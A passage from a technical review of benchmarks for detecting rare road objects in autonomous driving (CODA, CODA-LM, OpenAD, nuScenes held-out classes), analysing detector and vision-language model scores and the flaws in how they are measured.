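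The loss on common classes could come from new places and cameras, or from the choice of objects, since CODA includes a pedestrian or a truck only if it is unusual in some way. The ONCE part of CODA, which comes from China, allows a partial check. On its common classes, six closed-set detector designs have a mean AR of 29.1% when trained on SODA10M's Chinese roads and 29.6% when trained on BDD100K's American roads. Training on Chinese roads gave no visible advantage, which suggests that the unusual objects matter more. However, SODA10M has few labelled images, which may have offset any advantage.

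Novel classes still reduce recall substantially. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has a recall of 58.1% on common classes and 17.7% on novel ones in the same images. Size explains some of this gap, because many novel objects are small cones and posts, while most common objects are large. Among objects larger than about 96 by 96 pixels, the detector's AR is 30.1% for common classes and 15.9% for novel ones. The AR ratio is about two to one, compared with nearly three to one for objects of all sizes.

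The detectors do draw boxes around some objects they have no class for. Common classes make up less than a tenth of CODA's objects, so even at an AR of 27.2% they can contribute only about 2.7 of the 8.3 points that Cascade R-CNN scores on CORNER. Most of the rest must come from novel objects that it labelled as vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. The estimate is rough because COMMON averages over three classes, but it shows why the class-agnostic score matters, since these boxes would have earned no credit if Li and colleagues had required correct labels.

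AR's strict overlap thresholds lower the scores further. RetinaNet has an AR of 12.8%, but it finds 23.2% of the objects at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Overlap also affects the ranking. When trained on BDD100K, Deformable DETR is well behind RetinaNet on AR, at 9.0%, but nearly level at the 0.5 threshold, at 22.2%, because it finds almost as many objects but draws looser boxes around them. Still, no detector in the experiment finds much more than a quarter of CODA's objects even at 0.5, and the ORIGIN scores use the same strict thresholds, so overlap explains the low scores better than it explains the drop from ORIGIN to CODA.

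The number of boxes a detector returns affects how it compares with others. When trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet returns an average of 86 boxes per image and Cascade R-CNN returns 21. RetinaNet has the higher CORNER score, 11.9% to 8.3%. When each keeps only its ten most confident boxes, RetinaNet scores 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN scores 5.5%. RetinaNet's lead therefore comes from low-confidence boxes, many of which a vehicle would discard.

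Ten boxes would be enough for most scenes, which have about four labelled objects on average, but detectors usually give ordinary traffic higher confidence, so its boxes can crowd out those for rare objects. For example, RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has a ten-box AR of 4.8% when all its boxes are considered, but 5.9% on novel objects when Li and colleagues consider only its boxes for novel classes. The second score is higher even though barriers that the detector labelled as cars no longer count as found.

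The proposal network in Faster R-CNN is designed to find objects of any class, but when trained on BDD100K it scores 10.6% on CORNER, no better than the full detector's 10.7%. Many rare objects are therefore missed before the detector tries to classify anything, which is consistent with training having taught it to treat unlabelled objects as background. Li and colleagues point out that the proposal networks do worse than RetinaNet despite producing 1,000 boxes per image. But standard AR counts only the best 100, so most of those boxes may not have counted towards the score.

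### An open-world detector and one-shot learning

ORE was the only detector in the main comparison that could label an object "unknown". It extends Faster R-CNN with an energy score. This score is computed from a detection's class outputs and should differ between known and unknown objects. ORE estimates the distribution of scores for each group, then assigns a new detection to the group whose distribution fits its score better.

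ORE's AR on novel objects was 3.4%, and its recall at an IoU of 0.5 was 7.6%. On the ONCE part, its AR was 2.0%. It scored somewhat higher than Faster R-CNN on CORNER (8.3% against 6.8%) but lower on common classes (18.5% against 23.9%). Li and colleagues show ORE finding a traffic cone and a sign that Faster R-CNN misses, and they call the improvement impressive, but such successes were probably rare, given the overall scores.

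Even these scores may be too favourable. In the main text, Li and colleagues say they estimated the energy distributions from SODA10M's validation set. In the appendix, they say they also used "the whole CODA", which was the test set. If the appendix is right, the test objects influenced the rule ORE uses to separate "known" from "unknown", though not the detector's weights. In that case, the NOVEL score is not a clean test of unknown objects, and its low value is more discouraging because ORE had this advantage.

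Li and colleagues also tested two methods designed to learn from few examples. They gave each method one labelled example of each of CODA's 34 classes and repeated each test five times. The better one, DeFRCN, reached an AR of 6.7% averaged over classes, and 4.5% when they pooled the objects and ignored class names. The pooled score is below that of every SODA10M detector in the table, none of which had trained on CODA, so one example per class evidently does little for a detector that has learned to ignore objects such as strollers.

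### Detection scores since 2022

Entrants to the 2022 SSLAD challenge could use far more relevant data, because the rules let them train on SODA10M and ONCE, the sources of most of the challenge's CODA2022 images. The winning entry, described by Zhao, Duan and colleagues in *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022*, used large amounts of unlabelled data to train both a closed-set and an open-set model. The runner-up, *Learn to Detect Corner Case with Semi supervised Learning*, used a strong detector to label images automatically and trained a faster detector on those labels. It scored 3.06 on the challenge's sum of four measures. The *3rd place technical report* describes a detector with seven outputs for common classes and one for everything novel, which scored 2.83.

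If each measure has a maximum of 1, the runner-up averaged about 77%. The sum also counts ordinary traffic, and the entrants trained on the same kinds of roads as the test set, so the runner-up did not necessarily find 77% of the rare objects. The scores suggest that familiar data and automatic labels help, but they cannot be compared with the 12.8% from the original experiment.

A larger change came from models trained on web images and text. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) introduced VL-SAM, which needs no list of classes and no driving data. A vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text, first names objects in the image. Its attention maps show which parts of the image it used for each name. VL-SAM then passes points from those areas to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object at a given point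 or box. VL-SAM reached an AR of 40.1% on CODA.

SAM itself limits this approach. Even with the true boxes as prompts, it reached an AR of only 54.1%, because its outlines did not always match the labelled boxes closely. VL-SAM reached about three quarters of that score.

One of VL-SAM's published recall figures looks doubtful. The reported recall is 90.1% at an IoU of 0.5, 50.5% at 0.75 and 40.1% averaged over all ten thresholds. For all three to be right, recall would have to fall steeply just above 0.5, stay almost level until 0.75 and then drop to nearly zero. A misprint seems more likely. But each figure is at least three times the best 2022 result, so whichever one is wrong, the other two still show a large improvement.

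VL-SAM's result also measures something different from the 2022 experiment, because a model trained on web images has probably seen thousands of traffic cones and barriers. The practical benefit for a vehicle is the same, but the score is weak evidence of how such a model handles objects that are also rare on the web. The 40.1% dates from October 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the present limit is probably higher.

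*VLM-C4L* (2025) selected 2,509 foggy images and 1,202 with glare from CODA and tested detectors on vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Although it uses CODA's images and measures, its scores measure how detectors handle domain shift on known classes rather than how well they detect rare objects.

Open-vocabulary detectors can miss an object because of its position in the image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to insert objects at random places on the road. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt, consistently missed objects in certain areas of an image but found them elsewhere in the same scene. These areas depended on the scene, the prompt and the detector. Each object in CODA appears only where the camera recorded it, so a miss could be due to the object or to its position.

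The ten-box results raise the possibility that better ranking could recover some rare objects without retraining the detector. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, tested this idea on a Deformable DETR trained on 80 everyday classes. For each box, they took the vector z of values in the detector's last hidden layer and computed

NAN(z) = ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₀ is the number of positive ones. The detector's own confidence barely separated unknown objects from background. The distance between the two groups of scores was 0.126, and the new measure raised it to 0.195. A small classifier that combined both with the size and position of the box raised it to 0.538, after training on about 400 labelled images.

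This suggests that a finished detector holds more information about unknown objects than its confidence scores show. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for driving, but their three main test sets are made up of everyday photographs. They increased the number of labelled unknown objects in one set from 433 to 1,853, partly because the earlier annotators had left out objects such as traffic cones. It is still unclear whether the method would move a stroller into the top ten boxes in a busy street.

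### Describing corner cases in words

CODA-LM, which Chen and colleagues built from the CODA2022 images, tests vision-language models on three tasks. In general perception, the model describes every obstacle that affects driving and explains why it matters. In regional perception, it describes one object inside a red rectangle and explains how that object affects the vehicle. In the third task, it advises the driver. A good answer might name the car ahead, note the red light and recommend preparing to stop.

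GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, drafted the reference answers. Without a set format, it tended to omit small obstacles or leave out why they mattered, so Chen and colleagues had it fill in a form with separate entries for vehicles, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, signs, lights, cones, barriers and other objects. Human annotators then corrected the drafts. The dataset has 4,884 scenes for training, 4,384 for validation and 500 for testing.

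A text-only version of GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the image. It compares each answer with the reference and gives it a mark from 1 to 10, which Chen and colleagues multiply by ten, so the lowest possible score is 10. For general perception, the judge deducts marks when an answer mentions an object that is not in the reference, even if the object is in the image.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, Chen and colleagues had people and models rank pairs of answers to about 50 questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human ranking in 84% of cases for general perception, 86% for regional perception and 90% for driving advice. GPT-4V, judging from the image without a reference, agreed in only 69% to 76% of cases. The sample was small, so the gap between the two models on general perception amounts to about seven pairs. Annotators also reviewed and corrected GPT-4's scores before publication.

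| Model | General perception | Regional perception | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5-8B | 41.1 | 57.2 | 48.5 |
| InternVL-1.5-20B | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

GPT-4V leads on general perception and driving advice, but it also drafted the references for both. Judging answers by whether they contain the same objects and the same kind of advice as the references may favour it, even after human corrections. Its lower score on regional perception, where it also drafted the references, suggests that any such advantage is limited. The smaller models' low scores are probably more informative. LLaVA, for example, described one bollard as a crosswalk.

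Chen and colleagues trained their own model, CODA-VLM, on CODA-LM's training and validation data. In a test on 200 images, this training alone raised the starting model's score from 15.8 to 53.4 for general perception and from 29.2 to 60.8 for driving advice. Higher image resolution and other changes added only a few points. Some of the gain from training must reflect better recognition of road objects, but the model also learned what a CODA-LM reference answer usually contains, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

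### Later scores and an unstable scale

The 2024 CODA-LM challenge drew 116 submissions from 56 teams. Chen and colleagues, reporting on the workshop, give the winner's final score only as 13.36% above CODA-VLM's and 156.02% above LLaVA-1.5's. If the final score is the mean of the three task scores, CODA-VLM scored 63.6 and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.2, and both comparisons put the winner at about 72.

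*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review that also covers the 2024 challenge, gives the winning system an "accuracy" of 83% for corner-case perception and 74% for driving advice. These look like scores from the judge model, so the 83% is probably not the share of objects the system identified. If that figure is for regional perception, the winner's mean of 72 implies a score of about 59 for general perception. That would make the winner only slightly better than GPT-4V at describing a scene without a marked object.

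Newer general-purpose models score higher on regional perception without special training. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.9 and InternVL3-8B scored 65.4, well above GPT-4V's 56.3 in 2024. They then added a small module that adjusts the image features using learned descriptions of the rare classes and inserts the three most likely class names into the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 75.4, close to CODA-VLM's 77.7, without retraining the language model.

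The module learns from labelled examples of the rare classes, so the task is no longer to recognize unknown objects. Its gains also vary widely by class. With the module, Qwen2.5-VL scores 91.7 on traffic cones but 58.4 on vulnerable road users, who include pedestrians and cyclists. High scores on cones could raise the overall score and hide weak results on the people a vehicle most needs to avoid.

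*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports much lower scores for the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 5.07 for regional perception, 4.37 for general perception and 5.20 for driving advice, apparently on the original scale of 1 to 10. Multiplied by ten, the regional score is 50.7, 17 points below the figure from Hu and colleagues. Older models show smaller differences. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 42.4 for regional perception in the original CODA-LM results and 50.8 in Hu and colleagues' tests.

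Different judge versions, prompts or ways of marking the object could each cause such differences. These are larger than many of the gains that new methods report, so only comparisons within one set of tests are reliable. In *Towards Safe Mobility*, a transport model called UniVLT scores 7.25 on regional perception, 5.18 on general perception (the highest in that comparison) and 5.62 on driving advice. Qwen3-VL, a newer general-purpose model, gives the best driving advice but describes the scenes less accurately than UniVLT. A model can evidently give plausible advice, such as slowing down and keeping a safe distance, without describing in detail what is on the road.

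### Naming an object without locating it

None of the CODA-LM tasks requires a model to output a bounding box. In regional perception, the red rectangle already shows where the object is, so a model that correctly describes a stroller inside it might have missed the stroller in the full image without the rectangle. General perception requires the model to find objects on its own, but the judge evaluates only text, so "a barrier on the right" can score well even if the model could not locate the barrier's pixels or estimate its distance.

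One of Chen and colleagues' tests on CODA-LM came closer to measuring localisation. They removed the red rectangle, gave the coordinates of its corners in the prompt instead, and asked for a description of the object there. GPT-4V's score fell from 56.3 to 12.9, barely above the minimum of 10, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 42.4 to 18.4. Shikra, a model trained to work with coordinates, lost only 2.6 points but started at 22.9. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle coordinates much better. To measure localisation directly on CODA, researchers would have to ask the models for boxes and score them by IoU, as they do with detectors.

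## OpenAD: 3D boxes and free-text labels for rare objects

A 2D box shows the direction of an object but not its distance. A vehicle needs a list of the objects around it with the position, size, orientation and velocity of each in metric units, as Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, point out. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with a height of

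h = fH / Z,

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If f is 1,200, a one-metre traffic cone 20 metres ahead and a two-metre crate 40 metres ahead are both 60 pixels tall. A detector can estimate the distance of a car from the usual size of cars, but it has no such guide for a crate it has never met.

CODA has only 2D boxes. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides 3D boxes and replaces the fixed class list with free-text names. It has 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, with 6,597 newly labelled corner-case objects and 13,164 common objects already labelled in those datasets. The names fall into 206 classes. The new objects include open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires, and unusual forms of common objects, such as a car with its doors open or a motorcycle under a rain cover.

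### Starting from images

CODA's search began with lidar clusters, but Xia and colleagues started OpenAD's search with camera images because lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails close to the road surface, or signboards hanging on walls.

OpenAD's filter is a vision-language model. It takes an image with boxes around the objects labeled in the original dataset and outputs whether any object without a box is on the drivable road and could affect driving, and if so, what it is. People then remove unsuitable scenes and draw 2D boxes around the corner cases.

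To make the 3D boxes, OpenAD groups the lidar points with the clustering algorithm that CODA used, then looks for a cluster that matches each 2D box. Annotators correct the result. If no cluster matches, they draw the 3D box by hand using several camera views. The position of a cable is probably less certain than that of a cement block, because few or no lidar points show how far away the cable is.

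The language model also names each object, marked by a red box, in at most three words. Xia and colleagues compared GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and InternVL 1.5 on 30 difficult examples, and InternVL did best. They estimate that InternVL named about 90% of all objects correctly, and people checked the names afterwards. Open manholes and fallen wires were especially hard to name. The models tended to name something nearby instead, and prompting them to reconsider did not reliably help.

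This difficulty suggests that the filter is biased too. Unlike CODA's search, which tends to lose objects that return few lidar points, the filter tends to lose objects that a language model misses. If the model misses a wire, it answers "no" and nobody reviews the scene, unless the scene also contains something more obvious. Detectors trained on web images and captions may miss many of the same objects, which would make their OpenAD scores somewhat too high. Xia and colleagues don't estimate how many corner cases the filter missed.

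The image-first method may also have shaped less of OpenAD than its description implies. OpenAD has 1,057 scenes from ONCE, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, the same numbers as CODA. It very likely reused CODA's scenes and added 250 each from Argoverse 2 and Waymo. However, the conference poster by Xia and colleagues places 101 of the nuScenes scenes in Boston, while CODA lists its nuScenes scenes as coming from Singapore. If the ONCE scenes are the same, CODA's lidar search still selected them.

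OpenAD has limited coverage of some driving conditions. Only 212 scenes are at night, 65 are in rain, and 241 are on expressways, where long-range detection matters most.

### Seen and unseen depend on the training set

For each source dataset, OpenAD marks an object as "seen" if its class appears in that dataset's training data and "unseen" if it doesn't. The poster gives the totals.

| Dataset | Scenes in OpenAD | Seen objects if a detector trains on it | Unseen objects |
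|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 250 | 18,220 | 1,541 |
| nuScenes | 134 | 14,739 | 5,022 |
| Waymo | 250 | 12,557 | 7,204 |
| ONCE | 1,057 | 10,706 | 9,055 |
| KITTI | 309 | 9,596 | 10,165 |

"Unseen" objects and "corner-case" objects are therefore different groups. Argoverse 2 has a long class list, so a detector trained on it has seen the classes of at least three quarters of the 6,597 corner-case objects. For a detector trained on KITTI, unseen objects outnumber corner-case objects, so they must include thousands that other datasets treat as ordinary.

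### A score for position and name together

A detection in OpenAD counts as correct only if both its position and its name are close enough to the label. OpenAD measures position by IoU in 2D and by the distance between the centres of the two boxes in 3D, with distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

To compare names, Xia and colleagues pass the predicted text and the true text through CLIP's text encoder, which turns each into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

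s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The thresholds for the name similarity s are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Scoring names by similarity avoids marking "trash can" wrong when the label is "garbage bin", as a fixed class list would. In 3D, the four distance thresholds and three similarity thresholds give twelve combinations, and the main AP and AR are averages over all twelve. The separate recall figures for seen and unseen classes are averaged over the four distances at only the strictest similarity threshold, 0.9.

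Suppose the true object is a stroller. The following similarities are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Predicted name | Similarity | Distance between centres | Accepted in the main score | Accepted in unseen recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "baby stroller" | 0.95 | 0.8 m | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| "shopping cart" | 0.80 | 0.3 m | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| "baby stroller" | 0.95 | 3.0 m | 3 of 12 | 1 of 4 |

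The box labelled "shopping cart" has the best position but adds nothing to unseen recall because its label is wrong. A correctly named box 3 metres from the object, almost the width of a lane, gets partial credit, even though the misnamed box is much more useful to a vehicle that must brake.

An object's name does matter for other decisions. Xia and colleagues argue that a system needs to know whether an object might suddenly move or whether the vehicle could safely drive over it. But similarity between words is an imperfect guide to this. "Plastic bag" and "sandbag" may have similar text vectors, although only the plastic bag is harmless to hit.

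The looser thresholds can instead accept wrong names. CLIP's text vectors are often fairly close together even for unrelated words, so a threshold of 0.5 probably rejects very few names. If so, the main AR partly measures position regardless of whether the name is right.

### From a 2D box to a 3D box

Few 3D driving datasets label more than a handful of classes, whereas 2D datasets cover hundreds or thousands. *Just Add Geometry* (2025) gives this as a reason to derive 3D labels from 2D detectors. Xia and colleagues also use a 2D detector but add a small trained network that converts its boxes to 3D.

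OpenAD presents two versions of its method, which use different 2D detectors. OpenAD-Y uses YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector that needs a list of object names. OpenAD-G uses GenerateU, an open-ended detector that generates a name for each region. Neither 2D detector receives further training.

The converter takes the part of the image inside a 2D box and predicts a depth for each cell of a grid. If lidar data are available, it projects the laser points onto the image and corrects the depths with a linear fit. It can then place each cell in space. For a cell at image position (x, y) with depth Z, the standard camera equations give

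X = Z(x − cₓ) / f and Y = Z(y − c_y) / f,

where (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the image. The result is a "pseudo point cloud" of the visible surface. One part of the network extracts features from these points, another extracts them from the image and depth grids, and a final layer combines both to predict the 3D box.

That final layer must also estimate the hidden side of the object. When Xia and colleagues replaced it with a geometric rule that fits a box around the visible points, AR fell from 22.0% to 13.6% in a version that used only the point features. Training a depth network with the converter helped even more, raising AR to 34.5% from the 23.3% achieved with a general depth model that received no further training.

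The converter learned from 3D boxes around nuScenes's ten common classes. None of those boxes labeled a stroller or a cement block, so its estimate of the full size of either object depends on shapes it learned from cars, cones and pedestrians.

### What the detectors find

The table shows selected 3D results in per cent. All the 3D components were trained on nuScenes, and "elsewhere" means the other four datasets.

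| Detector | Sensors | AP | AR | nuScenes, seen | nuScenes, unseen | Elsewhere, seen | Elsewhere, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 15.57 | 33.50 | 59.93 | 0.00 | 20.64 | 0.00 |
| Find n' Propagate | Lidar | 8.85 | 18.97 | 18.49 | 10.82 | 23.42 | 7.47 |
| OpenAD-Y | Lidar and camera | 15.54 | 36.07 | 29.99 | 12.73 | 25.88 | 14.17 |
| OpenAD-G | Lidar and camera | 15.14 | 34.46 | 14.54 | 11.15 | 26.48 | 16.95 |
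| OpenAD-Y + BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 16.22 | 47.12 | 62.69 | 12.05 | 35.62 | 13.60 |
| OpenAD-G + BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 16.30 | 48.25 | 64.84 | 10.59 | 39.11 | 16.85 |

BEVFusion, a closed-set detector that merges lidar and camera features in a top-down map, has twice OpenAD-Y's recall on seen classes in nuScenes. It scores zero on unseen classes, while OpenAD-Y reaches 12.73%.

BEVFusion's unseen recall is zero partly because of the scoring rule. BEVFusion can output only the names of its ten classes, and an unseen object belongs to none of them. Even if it drew a perfect box around every stroller but labeled it "barrier", its recall would still be zero, because the similarity between "barrier" and "stroller" would fall below the required 0.9. On CODA, where the main score does not depend on names, closed-set detectors found some novel objects but gave them the wrong names.

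BEVFusion's AR over all thresholds is 33.50%, but at the strict threshold it finds only 20.64% of seen objects and no unseen ones in the four datasets that supply 93% of the scenes. Many of its boxes must therefore be in roughly the right place but have names that pass only at 0.5 or 0.7. Some of these boxes will contain common objects with slightly different names, and others will contain rare objects with wrong names. A recall figure that ignored names would separate the two, but Xia and colleagues do not give one.

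The same rule may partly explain why VL-SAM had an AR of 40.1% on CODA but only 17.5% in OpenAD's 2D test. However, OpenAD also includes thousands of common objects, many of them probably small or distant, so naming may not be the main cause.

OpenAD-Y's 12.73% is low, even with names taken into account. The distance thresholds do not explain the low score, since two of the four accept errors of up to 2 and 4 metres. YOLO-World alone scores even lower in 2D, finding 10.16% of the unseen objects in the nuScenes scenes. The converter cannot find objects that YOLO-World missed, so the higher 3D figure probably comes from the more lenient position rule.

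The converter performs much worse without lidar. OpenAD-Y's overall AR falls from 36.07% to 13.89%, and the average position error among its accepted boxes rises from 1.06 to 1.34 metres.

The combined systems pool the boxes of both detectors after putting their confidence scores on a common scale. When two boxes overlap and have similar names, the systems keep only the one with the higher score. Combining OpenAD-Y with BEVFusion keeps nearly all of OpenAD-Y's recall on unseen classes and raises recall on seen classes above BEVFusion's, by about 3 points in nuScenes and 15 points elsewhere. AR rises by about 14 points, but AP rises by less than one. The open-vocabulary and open-ended detectors often draw boxes around irrelevant things such as the sky, or several boxes around parts of one object. OpenAD counts up to 300 boxes per scene, far more than a planner could treat as real obstacles.

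Training on more datasets also improves precision. When Xia and colleagues trained OpenAD-G's converter on nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI together, still using only common classes, AP rose from 15.1% to 19.4% and AR from 34.5% to 38.1%. Some of that gain comes from familiar cameras and streets, since Waymo and KITTI also supply test scenes.

### Gains on nuScenes that do not transfer

OpenAD also tests how well detectors handle domain shift on classes they know. One camera detector trained on nuScenes can score better than another on nuScenes but worse on other roads.

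| Detector and image network | Recall on seen classes, nuScenes (%) | Recall on seen classes, elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVStereo, ResNet-50 | 36.73 | 16.21 |
| BEVStereo, VoVNet-99 | 51.69 | 13.05 |
| SparseBEV, ResNet-50 | 60.04 | 7.48 |
| SparseBEV, VoVNet-99 | 61.36 | 7.09 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 39.38 | 15.85 |
| BEVFormer v2, ResNet-50 | 56.63 | 27.16 |

With a larger image network, BEVStereo gains 15 points on nuScenes but loses three on other datasets. SparseBEV has the highest recall on nuScenes, higher even than BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, but its recall is almost nine tenths lower on other datasets. Xia and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. BEVFormer v2 outperforms its predecessor on both nuScenes and the other datasets, so a gain on nuScenes doesn't have to come with a loss elsewhere.

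The five datasets name objects differently, which could lower every detector's recall outside nuScenes. This can't explain why SparseBEV's recall falls so much further than BEVFormer v2's, because both detectors use the same class names. The nuScenes column covers only 134 scenes, so small differences within it mean little.

This matters to a developer choosing a detector for rare objects, because a model that fails to recognize something as common as a car under a different camera is unlikely to do better with a fallen crate.

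### What is unseen for a model trained on web images

OpenAD labels objects as seen or unseen relative to a driving dataset, but YOLO-World and GenerateU were trained on large collections of other images, which may include the unseen objects. As with VL-SAM on CODA, their recall on unseen objects shows how well general knowledge carries over to driving scenes, but it is weak evidence of how well they detect objects that appeared in no training image.

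The list of names given to an open-vocabulary detector also complicates the result. Xia and colleagues built the list from the common classes of all five datasets and two general phrases, "object that affects traffic" and "others". But they count an object as unseen if nuScenes lacks its class, even if another dataset has it. Of the 5,022 objects unseen for nuScenes, at least 3,481 belong to classes that Argoverse 2 has. Depending on which of those classes count as common, the list may have contained the right word for many of the "unseen" objects. An object whose name was not on the list had almost no chance of being matched, because neither general phrase is likely to reach a similarity of 0.9 with a label like "cement block". GenerateU needs no list, which may be why OpenAD-G does better than OpenAD-Y on unseen objects outside nuScenes, at 16.95% against 14.17%.

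Other 3D studies allow similar overlap. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) treats some nuScenes classes as novel, but its training word list includes every novel class name. The list includes "animal", "debris" and "pushable pullable object". *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* notes that the usual test also gives the detector the full class list in advance, so it measures agreement with that list rather than the ability to discover anything outside it.

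The choice of novel classes can affect the score more than the choice of detector. In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) scored the fixed predictions of one detector, DetAny3D, on 5,000 random sets of ten classes from an indoor dataset. The mean AP was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The worst possible set gave 0% and the best 38.9%. A gain of a few points on a paper's own selection of novel classes may therefore reflect the selection more than the method.

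Gladkova and colleagues prefer to test on unfamiliar datasets and accept that some classes will be familiar. This resembles driving in a new city, where a vehicle meets mostly familiar classes, but it can't show how a detector handles an object of a new class. Unfamiliar datasets are also becoming scarce. *3D-MOOD* (2025) uses Argoverse 2 to test detectors on base and novel classes in unfamiliar scenes, but DetAny3D's training data already included it.

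Xia and colleagues partly protect OpenAD against this problem by withholding part of the class list and running online challenges for 2D and 3D detection, so entrants cannot simply add every test name to their prompts. However, the source images are public, and web-trained models' training data may include them or similar street scenes. Open manholes and fallen wires may be OpenAD's best test of unfamiliar objects, because the language models had trouble naming them, but the published results don't include separate scores for these objects.

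### Is the main problem naming or position?

OpenAD's combined score doesn't show whether a detector failed because of a poor box or a wrong name. Two studies from 2026 that separate these errors on other datasets reach opposite conclusions.

Gladkova and colleagues tested detectors that predict 3D boxes from a single camera image. On Argoverse 2, they compared AP, which requires the correct class, with recall that ignores class and accepts any box with a 3D IoU of at least 0.15.

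| Detector | Recall without names (%) | AP, mean over classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube R-CNN with new names | 28.6 | 11.1 |
| OVMono3D | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| DetAny3D | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| WildDet3D | 32.6 | 4.8 |

Gladkova and colleagues took the boxes from Cube R-CNN, a closed-set detector, without changing them, and used SigLIPv2, a model that matches images with text, to choose a new name for each. This combination has almost five times the AP of OVMono3D. Most of that gap probably comes from the names and confidence scores, since the two methods find a similar share of objects. In one image, the detectors placed their boxes well around an ordinary vehicle but variously called it a truck, a truck cab, a railed vehicle and a large vehicle.

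Prompt wording can have a similar effect. In a test on KITTI, WildDet3D's AP fell from 18.6% with plain class names to 5.4% with longer phrases such as "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". Developers who rely on prompts to find rare objects would need to test the wording as carefully as the detector.

Deniz and Koçyiğit found that position was the larger problem. They used SAM3, a successor to SAM that outlines every object matching a short phrase, and gave it 13 prompts covering the ten nuScenes classes. For each outline, they collected the lidar points inside it, removed points much nearer or farther than the median, and fitted a box by fixed rules, without training.

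This reached an AP of 29.8%, half the 59.6% of CenterPoint, a lidar detector trained on labelled 3D boxes. SAM3 outlined and correctly named 84% of the objects in range. When Deniz and Koçyiğit kept SAM3's names and scores but used CenterPoint's boxes wherever the two systems agreed on an object, AP rose to 41.3%. Better boxes closed more than a third of the gap with CenterPoint, and much of the rest came from mixed-up classes and poorly ranked confidence scores.

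The different class lists help explain the disagreement. Argoverse 2 separates regular vehicles, large vehicles and truck cabs, which makes naming hard. The ten nuScenes classes are easier to tell apart, but the benchmark's smallest distance threshold, 0.5 metres, requires accurate boxes. Rare objects are likely to be hard both to name and to box, because their names are less predictable and their sizes less familiar.

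The method's fixed rules also depend on known classes. When only one side of an object is visible, they complete the box using the average dimensions of its class in nuScenes's training data, such as 4.62 metres for the length of a car. These averages don't cover an object like a sofa on the road. SAM3 could outline the sofa if given the word, but the vehicle would still need another way to estimate the size of the hidden part. The test can't measure how well the method handles such objects, because nuScenes counts any detection outside its ten classes as false.

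An alternative is to find objects in 3D without naming them. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called OP3Det to do this from point clouds and images, and report AR up to 16.0% higher than earlier open-world 3D detectors. Its main outdoor test was on KITTI, which labels few classes, so the results give little evidence about how well it detects fallen cargo. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) use web-trained image and depth models to improve a 3D detector on rare but labelled classes such as construction workers. They report large gains, but their detector has at least a few examples of these classes to learn from.

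The 2D detectors in OpenAD's published results are dated. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) shows examples of a successor to VL-SAM finding sacks and cranes in CODA images, but gives no score. On LVIS, a set of everyday photographs with 1,203 classes, *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) raised AP for detection without a class list from 31.8% to 44.8%, and to 51.7% with SAM3. OpenAD's converter accepts boxes from any 2D detector, so a newer one would probably raise the 12.73%. It would help less with the position errors, because the converter would still have learned its 3D shapes from ten common classes.

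## Rare classes held out of training: lidar detection on nuScenes

OpenAD can't show whether an object is unfamiliar to a detector that learned from web images, but researchers have more control over what a detector has seen if they train it themselves. They take a dataset with labels for some rare classes, remove every training scene that contains any of those classes, and train a detector on the rest. They then test it on real scenes that contain both known objects and the held-out classes. The test objects already have labels, so nobody has to search a log for them. However, the unknown objects can come only from classes that annotators thought to name.

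*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced BDD-Anomaly, an early camera example built from 8,000 BDD100K images. Its held-out classes are motorcycles, bicycles and trains. The 810 images that contain at least one of these objects form the test set for anomaly segmentation, and the rest are split into 6,280 for training and 910 for validation.

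Bicycles and motorcycles are common on roads. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a later anomaly benchmark, excluded BDD-Anomaly partly because its held-out objects also appear in Cityscapes, the dataset on which most street segmentation networks train. Open-vocabulary studies often hold out common classes too. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* treats four, seven or all ten of the standard nuScenes classes as novel, depending on the test. Lidar detectors usually train from scratch on driving data, so it is easier to ensure that a held-out class is new to them.

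### The background problem

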